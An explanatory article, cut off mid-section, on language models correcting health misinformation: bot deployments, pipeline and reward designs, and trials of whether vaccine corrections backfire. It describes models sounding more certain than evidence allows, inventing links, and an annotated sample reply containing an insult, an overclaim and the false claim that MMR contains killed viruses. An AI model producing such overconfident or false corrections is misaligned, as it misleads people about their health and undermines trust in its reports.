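# Language Models Correcting Health Misinformation: Tone, False Confidence, Errors and Public Trust

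## What is machine-written counterspeech against health misinformation?

Health misinformation is false or misleading information about illness, treatment or prevention. *Speaking at the Right Level* (Song, Anik and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Reddit user who refuses mammograms because "it is the squishing that causes cancer". Counterspeech answers such a message with argument or evidence instead of removing or hiding it, as a moderator would. Most counterspeech about health is correction, or debunking, which means telling people that a claim is wrong and giving accurate information in its place.

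Doctors, volunteers and professional fact-checkers have replied to health misinformation for years, but they cannot keep up. Anik, Song and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Evidence-Based Counterspeech Against Health Misinformation* that ordinary users struggle to find reliable evidence and face more false posts than they can answer. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, drafts a fluent answer in seconds, but that answer can insult the person it addresses, claim more certainty than the evidence allows, or get a fact wrong. A reader who notices may think less of the health agency the answer cites.

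### Where the text appears

Machine-written corrections reach people as public replies by a bot, drafts that a human checks and posts, notes beneath a post, and answers in a private chat. These settings differ in who reads the text and who reviews it beforehand.

DebunkBot, a chatbot that academic researchers designed to argue people out of conspiracy theories, now replies in public. One of the researchers, David Rand of Cornell University, said in a Wall Street Journal interview carried by To Vima that versions of the bot on the social network Bluesky assess posts in which users tag them. The person who wrote the post sees the answer, and so may bystanders, who read the exchange but did not post the claim. Rand expected versions for X and Facebook soon. The project was still active on 1 December 2026, when *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) described its use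 against theories that had only begun to spread.

Grok, the chatbot on X, does similar work on a much larger scale. Users tag it under a post to ask whether the post is true, and *Asking Grok* (2026) points out that other users can see the answer. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 such requests in English to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Some answers are not corrections, and *Fact-check?* (2026) has separate categories for Grok's outright verdicts, its mixed answers, and its replies that decline or hedge.

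Some operators have a person review or edit the model's drafts before readers see them. Renee DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several election cycles, built a bot that searches for evidence and drafts corrections, using several models that check one another's work. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) says she still approves each submission because the system is "sometimes a bit janky". X plans to have human writers "refine" notes that bots propose, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. Researchers have also run a trial of AI-assisted reply writing. Anik and colleagues had this use in mind when they asked annotators which of two drafts they would prefer to use themselves.

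Community Notes is the fact-checking system on X. Contributors write short, sourced notes on posts they consider misleading, other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X has let people generate notes automatically since July 2025. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In October, DiResta reported that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme.

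R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Raters liked the AI notes' directness, sourcing and neutral tone, and their most common complaint was that a note was unnecessary. These results are good, but they measure volunteer raters' approval and don't show whether the notes changed anyone's beliefs.

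Source attribution is the label that tells readers who wrote a message, such as a chatbot or a health ministry. On Community Notes the label is a pseudonym, so readers of a note may not know whether a person or a bot wrote it. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan runs a bot for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation. The bot's alias is Kind Raspberry Chickadee, and his own is Melodious Glacier Quail.

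Private chat is probably the most important setting for health questions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites an estimate by the research group KFF that a third of Americans turn to chatbots for medical guidance. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) cites a lower figure from West Health and Gallup, that one in four Americans use AI for health information. Nobody else reads these exchanges, so no bystander can object to a mistake.

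On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as answering only from official government sources. Gounder, a physician, asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects for a CBS News report, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. Two weeks later, *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) described a similar exercise at the University of Pennsylvania. DebunkBot also has a private version, a free website that Rand recommends to people who want to prepare for an argument with a believer.

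DiResta's and Mahadevan's bots deal with elections and politics, and DebunkBot deals with conspiracy theories in general. Two research prototypes from a group at the University of North Texas deal only with health. Their designers published the models' instructions, so outsiders can trace the source of a bad reply.

### From a false post to a finished reply

Anik and colleagues' framework uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model fetches documents and then writes its answer from them. It divides the work among five "agents," each a search tool or a language model with one fixed task. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, generates all the text.

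The process starts with a post already judged false. The researchers collected 1,161 such posts from Reddit, about COVID-19, influenza and HIV. Human annotators identified 330 of them, and a classifier trained on their labels found the other 831. On test posts, about 18% of those the classifier flagged as misinformation were not. The language model may therefore be asked to refute a post that is true, and its instructions give it no way to decline. Note-writing bots on X can decline. Mahadevan's bot writes nothing unless the evidence directly addresses the claim, and the search prompt in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) has the model return an empty result when it cannot find enough evidence.

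Two agents then look for evidence. One searches a fixed collection of documents from bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), by exact keyword and by similarity of meaning. The other sends the post itself to the DuckDuckGo search engine and extracts sentences from the resulting pages. A query in the words of a rumour can return pages that repeat the rumour, so the researchers filter the results to keep the average accuracy score above 0.65, though individual passages can still score well below that. The best source may also be missing. DiResta found that government websites often block automated retrieval, so her bot had to rely on journalists and fact-checkers for facts that officials had already published.

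The filtering step can make the counterspeech sound more certain than its sources. A summarising agent ranks the passages, keeps the top ten and condenses them, with instructions to remove "redundant or speculative information". It is also meant to resolve conflicts between sources. But sources sometimes conflict because the evidence is unsettled, and an early report of a rare side effect is speculative almost by definition. If the summary leaves out hedging, which is wording that marks a claim as uncertain, such as "probably" or "the evidence so far suggests", the drafting model has nothing from which to restore it.

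The drafting agent must open with empathy for the user's concerns, correct the claim in simple terms, cite two or three references and stay under 120 words. The opening makes the reply a two-sided correction, which states the audience's concern before answering it. The prompt also requires a refutation "in a confident yet respectful manner" for every post, however strong or weak the evidence is. This works against calibration, the match between how sure a source sounds and how often it is right.

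A refining agent edits the draft, mostly for tone. The designers tell it to make the draft more polite and clearer, to add references from trusted sources "if available", and not to remove or alter "any factual information". If the model obeys that last instruction, it will leave false statements in the draft. The printed prompt includes only the post and the draft, not the evidence, so any reference the model adds has to come from its memory. An earlier version of Mahadevan's bot invented links, and the current version discards any note in which the model wrote a web address itself.

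The full framework mainly made the replies more polite. On an automatic politeness scale from 0 to 1, a bare request for counterspeech scored 0.44 and the full framework 0.88, but a better prompt alone, without retrieval, reached 0.84. The score for factual accuracy, assigned by a language model that compared each reply with the retrieved evidence, rose only from 0.81 to 0.86. In Anik and colleagues' own figures, adding the refining agent raised politeness from 0.79 to 0.88 but lowered informativeness from 0.82 to 0.78, although they credit the agent with the best performance on all dimensions.

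Human annotators preferred the refined version in 72% of comparisons. When three annotators compared the framework with two simpler retrieval systems on 100 posts, they chose its reply as the most effective in 47% of cases, against 32% and 21% for the other two. They were judging how persuasive a reply looked. The study did not test whether the replies changed the minds of people who believed the rumours.

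### Training a model to suit its reader

Song and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the multi-agent framework, criticize most systems for writing the same reply for everyone. Their system writes for readers with low, medium or high health literacy, the ability to understand, judge and use health information. It retrieves evidence at the right level of difficulty for the reader. They train the model by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model towards those that score well.

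Everything depends on the score, which the researchers call the reward. It is a weighted sum:

r = α · r_read + (1 − α) · r_pref

They set α at 0.5, so readability and reader preference count equally. Readability comes from the Flesch-Kincaid Reading Ease formula, which rates a text by the length of its sentences and words. High numbers mean easy reading. The target is 80 to 100 for low literacy, 60 to 79 for medium and 0 to 59 for high. If F is the reply's rating, L and R the lower and upper limits of the target range, and s a number that sets how sharply the reward falls off at those limits, then

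r_read = σ((F − L)/s) − σ((F − R)/s)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. Inside the range the first term is close to 1 and the second close to 0, so the difference is close to 1. Outside the range the two terms nearly cancel. With a target of 80 to 100 and s set at 2 for illustration, a reply rated 90 earns about 0.99, one rated 80 earns 0.5, and one rated 70 earns less than 0.01.

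Ideally, readers would rate which replies they prefer, but recruiting them is expensive, so the researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, play a reader of the given literacy level and grade each reply from 1 to 5. In training, the model being trained writes four replies to a post. The program compares their rewards and makes replies like the better ones more likely, with a penalty that keeps the model from changing too much from its original version.

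The reward has no separate term for truth. If one draft describes a vaccine's virus as weakened and an otherwise identical draft describes it as killed, both earn the same reward unless the simulated reader, who sees the post and the reply but no evidence, catches the mistake. The reward has no term for certainty either, and it may encourage overconfidence. The simulated reader with low literacy gives top marks to a reply that "completely corrects the misinformation", and an admission that researchers do not yet know something could look incomplete. Qualifying clauses also lengthen sentences, which makes them harder to read.

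Simplification can also introduce errors. One sample reply for readers with low literacy describes a vaccine as "made from a tiny, weak part of the virus". That is a fair description of some vaccines, but not of the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which carry genetic instructions and no piece of the virus.

After training, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.84 on politeness, compared with 0.41 for the same model with a detailed prompt. Its factual accuracy, which the researchers checked only afterwards, also rose slightly. The training was meant to raise simulated readers' preference for the replies, but that score slipped from 0.75 to 0.74. Two experts read 50 of the replies written for readers with high literacy and found stock openings such as "Thank you for sharing", too much information and a detached tone, although the politeness classifier had scored replies in that category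 0.98 out of 1.

### An example, annotated

Suppose a parent writes that the measles vaccine causes autism, and that a nephew stopped talking soon after his injection. A model might produce this reply, in which the labels in brackets mark three faults:

> Only someone who has never opened a medical journal could believe this (*hostile phrase*). Studies of hundreds of thousands of children have found no higher rate of autism among those who had the MMR vaccine. There is zero chance it has ever contributed to autism in any child (*overclaim*). The vaccine contains only killed viruses (*factual slip*), and it protects against measles, which can be fatal.

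The second sentence is correct and would have been enough on its own. The hostile opening adds no evidence and insults a worried relative. It may also provoke reactance, the resistance people feel when a message seems to threaten their freedom to choose. A refining step like the one in the multi-agent framework would probably remove the opening.

The overclaim is harder to catch because it supports the correct conclusion. Studies of this kind compare rates between groups of children, so they can rule out any effect large enough to show up in those rates. That is ample reason to vaccinate, but the studies cannot show that the risk is exactly zero for every child. Instructing a model to sound confident makes this kind of overclaim more likely.

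The claim that the MMR vaccine contains killed viruses is false. The vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, contains weakened live viruses, so doctors do not give it to pregnant women or people with severely weakened immune systems. A reader in one of those groups could be harmed by trusting the reply. A refining agent that is not allowed to change factual information would leave the false sentence in place and make it more pleasant to read.

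A better reply might run as follows:

> It is frightening when a child stops talking, and the timing makes the vaccine look like the cause. Signs of autism often become noticeable around the age when children get their first MMR dose. Studies of hundreds of thousands of children have found no higher rate of autism among those who were vaccinated. Fever and a mild rash are fairly common after the vaccine, and a few people should not have it, so it is worth asking a doctor.

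Models can write in this register. Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information* quotes an answer from GPT-4, now an old model, that there is "no credible scientific evidence" for a link between vaccines and autism. That wording describes the evidence firmly without guaranteeing that nothing could ever happen to anyone.

### What a correction can change

The parent in the example might react to a reply in several ways, and researchers measure them separately.

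| Outcome | A typical measure |
|---|---|
| Belief in the claim | Agreement with "The MMR vaccine causes autism", from 0 to 100 |
| Vaccination intention | How likely the parent says they are to vaccinate their child |
| Behaviour | Whether the child's medical record shows the dose |
| Trust in the corrector | How honest and competent the bot or person seems |
| Trust in health institutions | Confidence in a health ministry, the WHO or doctors in general |

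A correction can affect people's beliefs, their feelings about the bot and their behaviour differently. A parent may accept that the vaccine does not cause autism and still decline it because it can cause a fever, or resent the bot and vaccinate anyway. Intention is easier to measure than behaviour because researchers can ask about it in a survey, but many people who mean to vaccinate never make the appointment. A correction that makes people doubt everything they read will lower belief in true claims as well as the false one. Researchers therefore also measure discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, as the gap in belief between the two.

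A correction backfires if it leaves people worse off on a stated outcome than no correction would have. The same correction can make beliefs more accurate and still reduce trust, so "backfire" means little unless the outcome is named. Familiarity backfire is a narrower, proposed effect in which repeating a myth to refute it makes the myth feel truer later.

It is hard to know what someone would have believed without a correction, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without it. Rand describes a participant whose belief that Jews control the media fell from 89 to 20 out of 100 during a chat with a debunking bot. We can't tell from this one case how much of the drop came from the bot's arguments and how much from, say, a wish to please the researchers.

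A randomised experiment deals with this by randomly assigning people to read either the correction or something unrelated. With enough people, the two groups will be similar on average in age, politics, suspicion of doctors and everything else before they read anything. Any later difference between the groups that is too large to be explained by chance can then be attributed to the correction.

Suppose 1,000 people take part, 500 in each group. Afterwards, belief that the MMR vaccine causes autism averages 46 out of 100 in the comparison group and 40 among those who read the correction, a difference of 6 points. Another 1,000 people would have given a slightly different number. Researchers express that uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true difference in 95 of 100 repeated studies. If individual answers typically lie about 30 points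 from their group's average (the standard deviation), the interval runs from roughly 2 to 10 points. It excludes zero, so the correction very probably lowered belief, though perhaps by very little.

With only 50 people in each group, the same 6-point difference would have an interval from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 6. Such a study could neither rule out nor demonstrate that the correction backfired by increasing belief in the misinformation. An interval that includes zero also does not prove that a correction has no effect.

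Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results to Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Here d is 6 divided by 30, or 0.2. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A d of 0.2 means that about 58% of the people who read the correction hold the false belief less strongly than the average person in the comparison group. An ineffective correction would give 50%. The effect on one reader is slight, but millions might see an automated reply, so it could make many people's beliefs more accurate or less.

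## Do corrections of health claims backfire?

Much of the worry that correcting health myths backfires comes from one trial with American parents. In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (2014), Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues reported that a text refuting the link between the MMR vaccine and autism made parents less likely to believe in the link. But the parents who had the least favorable views of vaccines became less willing to vaccinate. If that result holds generally, a bot that corrects vaccine myths could make people better informed but lower vaccination rates.

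### Better informed and less willing

The trial ran in June and July 2011 with 1,759 parents from a nationally representative panel. The researchers asked each parent eight questions about their attitude to vaccines, and about twelve days later randomly assigned them to read one of five messages. One message, taken almost verbatim from the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, explained that research has found no link between MMR and autism. Three others covered the dangers of measles, mumps and rubella, one with a list of symptoms, one with a mother's story of her baby's stay in hospital, and one with photographs of sick children. The comparison group read about the pros and cons of feeding birds.

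The correction lowered belief that "some vaccines cause autism in healthy children" (odds ratio 0.55, 95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.79). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect, and 0.55 means the correction nearly halved the odds of stronger agreement.

The researchers also asked how likely the parents would be to give MMR to another child, if they had one. Among the 678 parents with the least favourable attitudes, the correction lowered intention to vaccinate (odds ratio 0.36, interval 0.20 to 0.64). An estimated 70% of these parents would say they were "very likely" to vaccinate after reading about birds, compared with 45% after reading the correction. Intention also fell in the sample as a whole (odds ratio 0.52), but because of this group. Among the other parents, the estimates were of higher intention,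 but the intervals were too wide to be sure. The correction backfired on vaccination intention but succeeded on belief, whereas the researchers had predicted that both would get worse among the least favourable parents.

The parents with the "least favourable" attitudes were lukewarm about vaccines more than opposed to them. They averaged 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is the midpoint, and most of them planned to vaccinate if they saw no correction. Only about 135 of them saw each message, so the fall from 70% to 45% is based on roughly 270 people.

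Nyhan and Reifler found a similar pattern with influenza in *Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?* (2015). They surveyed 1,000 American adults in October 2012, and 43% thought the flu vaccine could give you the flu. Some participants read a CDC text explaining that it cannot, some read about the dangers of flu, and some read nothing. In the sample as a whole, the correction lowered belief in the myth but did not change intention to vaccinate. Among the 226 people who were very or extremely worried about vaccine side effects, the correction lowered belief in the myth from 70% to 51%, but it also lowered the share who said they were likely to get the vaccine from 46% to 27%.

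This is weaker evidence than the MMR trial. Each of the three groups had only about 75 worried people, and the interval for the fall in intention barely excludes zero. The researchers questioned people again a month later, but 24% of those most worried about side effects had dropped out, and the researchers concluded that they could not draw valid inferences from the second round.

The flu text may also have given worried readers new concerns. It said that flu shots cause more soreness and redness than saltwater injections, and it listed reactions to the nasal spray, including chills, headache and tiredness. A person who fears side effects could accept that the vaccine doesn't cause flu and still become less willing to get vaccinated. The study can't distinguish that response from resistance to being corrected.

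Nyhan and Reifler cite a similar result from 1996. People who did not vaccinate their children against whooping cough saw the vaccine as less dangerous after reading accurate information about it, but felt less inclined to use it. However, when another researcher repeated the flu experiment as part of a larger survey, the correction did not backfire.

Nyhan then worked with Vermont's health department on two trials that tracked real vaccinations. Clayton, Flynn and colleagues tested a letter that answered common myths with facts in *Evaluating the Effects of Vaccine Messaging on Immunization Intentions and Behavior*. In the first trial, 678 parents read this letter, one of two other letters, or nothing, and six months later the researchers looked up 1,070 of their children in the state's immunisation registry. The myths-and-facts letter had no detectable effect on attitudes, beliefs, intention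 or vaccination. The estimated change in the share of children who were up to date was +1.7 percentage points, and the published standard error implies an interval from about −4 to +7 points.

That makes a large drop in vaccination across the whole sample unlikely. But fewer than a quarter of these parents had ever delayed or refused a vaccine, so the trial was a poor test of how reluctant parents respond. The second trial was a better test, since most of its 618 children were overdue for vaccines. The share of children fully up to date was 5.5 percentage points lower in the myths-and-facts letter group than in the group sent the department's usual letter, but children in the myths-and-facts group had received a slightly larger share of their recommended doses. Chance could easily explain both differences, and the pandemic cut the trial short.

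### Why a correction might make things worse

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms by which corrections could backfire, and these would cause different patterns of harm. The likely pattern matters to anyone who writes corrections, or instructs a model to write them, because a remedy for one mechanism may not work for another.

Nyhan and colleagues favour the explanation that people defend the views they already hold. On this account, a parent who dislikes vaccines reads that they don't cause autism, can't dispute it, and thinks of other objections instead. A correction should then reduce belief in the false claim but also immediately reduce intention to vaccinate among people who already had doubts. The results of the MMR trial fit this explanation, but the researchers inferred it from those results and did not record what the parents were thinking. The one other concern they measured,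 about serious side effects of MMR, did not rise after the correction.

A stronger version, which researchers call worldview backfire, is that people defend the false claim and end up believing it more. This idea came from politics. The statisticians Sainani and Nuzzo, hosts of the podcast Normal Curves, describe the experiment behind it, which Nyhan and Reifler ran with 130 students in 2005. The students read a news article implying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and some also read a correction. Average belief in the claim was 2.4 out of 5 with or without the correction, but the correction lowered belief among liberals and raised it among conservatives.

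Several studies have failed to support that stronger version. Wood and Porter tested corrections of statements about American politics on American citizens and found no backfire on any issue in any ideological group, according to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018). Swire-Thompson (2022) lists at least eight studies that failed to find or replicate the effect. In *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) argues that later research and press coverage overstated how general the original finding was.

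In a familiarity backfire, a correction strengthens belief in a myth by making it more familiar. People tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before, and they may remember "vaccines cause autism" long after forgetting that it was called false. If so, belief in the myth should rise after a delay, when memory of the correction has faded. This could happen to anyone, whatever they think of vaccines, because it doesn't depend on a threat to their identity. The harm should be greatest when the correction repeats the myth and gives little explanation that a reader could remember later.

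The usual evidence that corrections backfire was an experiment with a CDC flyer on flu vaccine myths and facts. *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, an article on how to build support for childhood vaccination, says that most people could no longer tell the myths from the facts 30 minutes later. Writers also cited the experiment as evidence that the flyer made people less inclined to get vaccinated. But the experiment was never published, and *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* calls it "the only clear demonstration" of familiarity backfire.

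Sainani and Nuzzo found a draft in an internet archive. In it, people who had seen the flyer rated their likelihood of getting vaccinated at 3.2 out of 9, compared with 3.1 for people who had seen nothing. The flyer group rated the vaccine as less important, but the difference was not statistically significant. The draft may not be the final version, but its results are a weak basis for advising journalists and health educators to avoid repeating myths, as researchers did for years.

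Messages about a disease may also backfire by frightening people, who then attach their anxiety to the vaccine. In the 2014 trial, the photographs of sick children increased belief that vaccines cause autism. The story about the baby in hospital increased the estimated share of doubtful parents who thought serious side effects were very likely, from 7.7% to 13.8%. But fear cannot easily explain why intention to vaccinate fell after the autism correction, which was a calm summary of research.

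Reactance theory predicts that people who feel pushed will resent the message or its sender and move away from the recommended behaviour, whatever they come to believe about the facts. Commands or distrusted authorities should make this worse. *Evaluating source credibility effects in health labelling using vending machines* reports a possible case from a hospital, where a health label from a highly credible source increased sales of the products it was meant to discourage. The effect appeared only at the emergency department's machine and only in card sales, and reactance was one of three explanations the researchers considered. The next section covers experiments that test reactance more directly by varying the tone of a correction.

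### Does repeating the myth strengthen it?

The best published evidence for familiarity backfire in health came from *Misinformation lingers in memory* (Pluviano et al., 2017). It reported that a week after reading a list of vaccine myths and facts, people believed more strongly in side effects and in a link between vaccines and autism than a comparison group did, and they were less inclined to vaccinate. Pictures of sick children also backfired. The study had 120 participants in four groups, about 30 in each.

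Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the experiment with 380 people in Britain and the same materials. One group read ten myths, each followed by a fact. Other groups saw either an infographic comparing the risks of disease and vaccine, the frightening photographs, or unrelated advice on safer healthcare. The researchers also added a group that saw only the ten myths, each labelled as a myth, with no explanation. If making myths more familiar does harm, this format should do the most harm.

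Participants answered questions before reading, immediately after and again seven days later. Compared with the unrelated advice, no format increased false beliefs or changed vaccination intention at either later point. This included the bare myths and the photographs, so the trial counts against the fear explanation as well. The myths with facts immediately lowered concern about side effects and belief in the autism link. A week later both were still somewhat lower than in the comparison group, but the difference no longer passed the study's stricter test for multiple comparisons.

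Ecker and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Swire and colleagues (2017) that tried harder to provoke the backfire effect. Participants encountered each false claim three times. Some were older adults, whose memory for details is weaker, and some waited three weeks before the test. Corrections lowered belief in every condition.

Public replies may also introduce bystanders to a myth they had not heard before. Ecker and colleagues call the evidence that corrections spread new myths this way "mixed at best". Autry and Duarte reported a backfire effect when people saw a correction without the original claim. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* proposes that the corrections backfired because they read oddly, as people rarely deny something that nobody has said. Its experiments did not test that explanation directly.

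The worry about familiarity also led to advice about how to order a correction. The traditional structure puts the myth before the fact. The "fact sandwich" opens with a fact, mentions the myth and closes with another fact. A third approach gives only the fact. Morgan, Kornides and colleagues compared all three in *Different vaccination debunking interventions*, a randomised trial at the University of Pennsylvania with about 890 American adults who had concerns about vaccine safety.

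Penn Medicine's *What are the best ways to debunk COVID vaccine misinformation?* (2025) gives the wording of the messages tested. The myth-first version began "MYTH: The COVID-19 vaccine causes infertility" and continued with a paragraph on the lack of evidence for fertility problems and the recommendation that pregnant people get vaccinated. The sandwich version put the myth in the middle of that paragraph, and the fact-only version left the myth out. A comparison group saw no message. Because the facts barely differed between the three versions, any difference in their results should come from whether the myth appeared and where.

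None of the three structures lowered vaccination intention. Only myth-first, which experts had warned against, raised it, and only for booster doses among the 361 people who had already had at least two doses. CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine myth-busting can work, study suggests* reports no effect among the 531 people who had received one dose or none. Penn Medicine therefore described its result too broadly when it announced that people hesitant about the vaccine became more likely to consider it.

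The absence of backfire among those 531 people is also weaker evidence against backfire than it seems, because about 65% of them already had no intention of getting a dose in the next twelve months, so their intention could not fall. The trial does not show that myth-first works better than the other two structures either, since one message can differ significantly from no message without differing significantly from the other messages.

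The trials give little support to the concern that fact-checking does harm by making a misconception more familiar, though *Using a mental model approach to undercut the effects of exposure* (Jamieson, 2025) still lists this as a risk. A reply that names the myth once and then explains why it is wrong seems safe for most readers, and it tells them which claim is being corrected. The explanation matters more than whether the myth or the correction comes first. In Ecker and colleagues' trial, labelling a claim a "myth" without explanation did no harm but did not clearly help.

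### Tests on the people most likely to resist

Familiarity does not explain the 2014 result well, because belief in the false claim fell. It is harder to tell whether corrections lower intention among people with strong doubts.

Two psychologists in Germany studied corrections made in public debate. In six online experiments with 1,773 people, participants heard or read an interview with someone who rejected a scientific finding. Five experiments were about vaccination and one was about climate change. In some groups, nobody answered the denier. In others, an advocate for science gave the facts, exposed the denier's rhetorical trick, or did both. For instance, if the denier demanded that vaccines be 100% safe, the advocate could cite the vaccine's safety record or point out that no medical product can be 100% safe.

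Leaving the denier unanswered was the worst option. Rebutting the denier with facts protected people's intention to vaccinate by about 0.33 standard deviations (interval 0.24 to 0.43), and exposing the denier's misleading technique did about as well, at 0.31. Doing both brought no clear extra benefit. The rebuttals did not backfire among people with low confidence in vaccines or among American conservatives. Rebuttals protected these groups' intention more than other people's because the denier had lowered it more.

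These experiments resemble a social media reply more than the leaflet trials do, because the reader has just seen the false claim. But they answer a narrower question, since they compare a debate with an advocate to one where nobody contradicts the denier. The debate usually left people less favourable to the science than before, even with an advocate present. The vaccine in the debate was for an invented disease, "dysomeria", so nobody had a history of refusing it. The results may therefore not apply to parents defending a settled decision about their own child.

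A German trial in March 2021 tested a real health ministry campaign about COVID-19 vaccines. Its 588 participants, mostly recruited through Facebook, saw either seven infographics that refuted myths about the vaccines or seven that explained how vaccination centres worked. They knew that the material came from the government. The campaign had no detectable effect on average belief in the myths or average intention to get vaccinated. It lowered belief among people who had believed the myths moderately. Among those who had believed them most, it had no detectable effect on belief, but intention to get vaccinated was lower than in the comparison group (0.18 versus 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1).

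This looks like the 2014 pattern, and reactance is a natural explanation because the message came from a government. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and they warn that it had low statistical power. They also did not measure intention before the campaign.

The researchers also asked only the debunking group whether they had seen the campaign before, and excluded the 68 people who had. Removing people from only one side of a randomised comparison can undo the balance that randomisation creates. The excluded people had noticed a government vaccine campaign, so they may have been more sympathetic to vaccines, and the remaining debunking group did start with slightly lower confidence in vaccination than the comparison group. The researchers adjusted for this difference statistically, but may not have removed all of it.

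### When to believe a subgroup result

The evidence for backfire on intention comes mostly from subgroups, and subgroup findings are notoriously unreliable, partly because some arise by chance. The 2014 trial compared four messages with the bird text in three attitude groups, which makes twelve comparisons on intention alone. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Trying several ways of dividing the sample raises that probability further.

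The MMR result is stronger than that calculation might suggest. Nyhan and colleagues predicted it, and its interval, from 0.20 to 0.64, is far enough from 1 to remain significant after a strict correction for twelve comparisons. They also tested the difference between the groups directly and found it significant. This test was needed because a small group can miss the significance threshold by chance, so a significant effect in one group and none in another doesn't show that the effects differ. The size of the difference is almost unknown, though. The odds ratio comparing the effects in the most and least favourable groups was 8.27, with an interval from 1.19 to 57.49. The flu result could more easily be a fluke, because its subgroup was smaller and its interval was borderline. Significant results from small studies also tend to exaggerate effects, so even a real fall is probably smaller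 than 25 points.

A subgroup effect is plausible because people with doubts have objections to fall back on that others lack. An average can hide this effect if a few readers' intentions fall while many readers' stay the same. The failed replications do not rule it out, because their hesitant subgroups were also small. Ecker and colleagues found no backfire among the most hesitant third of their participants, but with only about 25 of these people for each format, they could have missed a moderate fall in intention.

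The choice of outcome also explains some of the disagreement. Much of the research that discredited the backfire effect measured belief, and the vaccine trials found no backfire in belief either. The declines appeared in intention to vaccinate, which Nyhan and colleagues and the flu study each measured with one question. Answers to a single question fluctuate. In Ecker and colleagues' trial, 20% of people who read only unrelated healthcare advice gave less favourable answers about vaccines straight afterwards than before, compared with 5% of those who read myths with facts. Counting the people whose answers became less favourable after a correction would therefore suggest backfire even when the correction had helped. Random assignment guards against this mistake because the comparison group fluctuates too, but a noisy measure still makes chance differences more likely in small groups.

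### Where a fall in intention is still plausible

The general claim that correcting a health myth strengthens it fails these tests. A more common problem is that corrections improve people's beliefs without changing their plans. *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia*, a review, cites a randomised experiment in ten countries in which corrections made beliefs more accurate but did not detectably change vaccine attitudes or intentions.

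Part of the reason may be that false claims were not driving the decision. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that misinformation has a small average effect on intentions in experiments. Correcting a myth will do little to change someone's decision about a vaccine if the myth had little influence on it. Nyhan and Reifler raise the possibility that belief in vaccine myths reflects a general dislike of vaccines, in which case refuting the myths one at a time would not change that dislike.

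A correction could plausibly still lower intention to vaccinate among people who already have strong doubts, particularly if it answers only one of their objections, or when it comes from an authority the audience distrusts. *Authority endorsements backfire and social norms fail to increase vaccination intent* reports an experiment with 1,420 parents in Kazakhstan, 76% of whom intended to vaccinate when they saw no endorsement. Endorsements from the president, the country's chief Muslim cleric and its chief sanitary doctor each lowered intention by about six or seven percentage points, although the doctor's result fell just short of statistical significance. The endorsements did not refute any myth, so the experiment shows only that official pressure can lower intention. A correction issued on behalf of a ministry could have the same effect.

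The content of a health agency's statement can matter as much as which agency issues it. The CDC has replaced its older statement on vaccines and autism with a more uncertain one, and Nautilus' *vaccine hesitancy in an era of misinformation* reports that people who read the new wording had lower vaccination intentions than people who read the old wording.

None of the trials described here has shown that a correction led to fewer actual vaccinations. In the MMR, flu and German trials, intention to vaccinate was lower straight after reading, and nobody knows whether the falls lasted. Pluviano and colleagues reported a fall a week after reading, but Ecker and colleagues could not reproduce it. The averages also conceal a problem for automated replies, because a bot addresses the person who posted the myth, and that person is more likely than bystanders to resemble the doubtful parents of 2011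 or the firm believers in the German trial. Bystanders to a public exchange probably resemble the broad samples in which corrections were harmless and often useful.

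## Does a confrontational tone make a correction fail?

Rude corrections can still work on bystanders. In a direct test with a health myth, insulting replies reduced belief in the myth about as much as polite ones did. Rudeness is more of a concern for its effect on the person who posted the claim, although the evidence for this comes from studies of hate speech and political news. Language models usually sound formulaic or condescending rather than angry, and training them to be warmer can make them less accurate.

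### Insults and bystanders

Bode, Vraga and Tully (2020), in *Do the right thing*, recruited 610 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and asked them to read a simulated Twitter feed as if it were their own. One of the six posts was a meme claiming that pasteurising milk (heating it to kill germs) destroys its nutrients. Some participants saw the meme without replies, while the others saw two users correct it, one linking to the CDC and the other to the US Food and Drug Administration.

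The replies gave the same facts and differed only in tone. The neutral version began "This isn't true." The affirming version said the subject "can be super confusing" before correcting the claim. The uncivil version began "Oh come on, don't be stupid", and its second reply called the poster an idiot.

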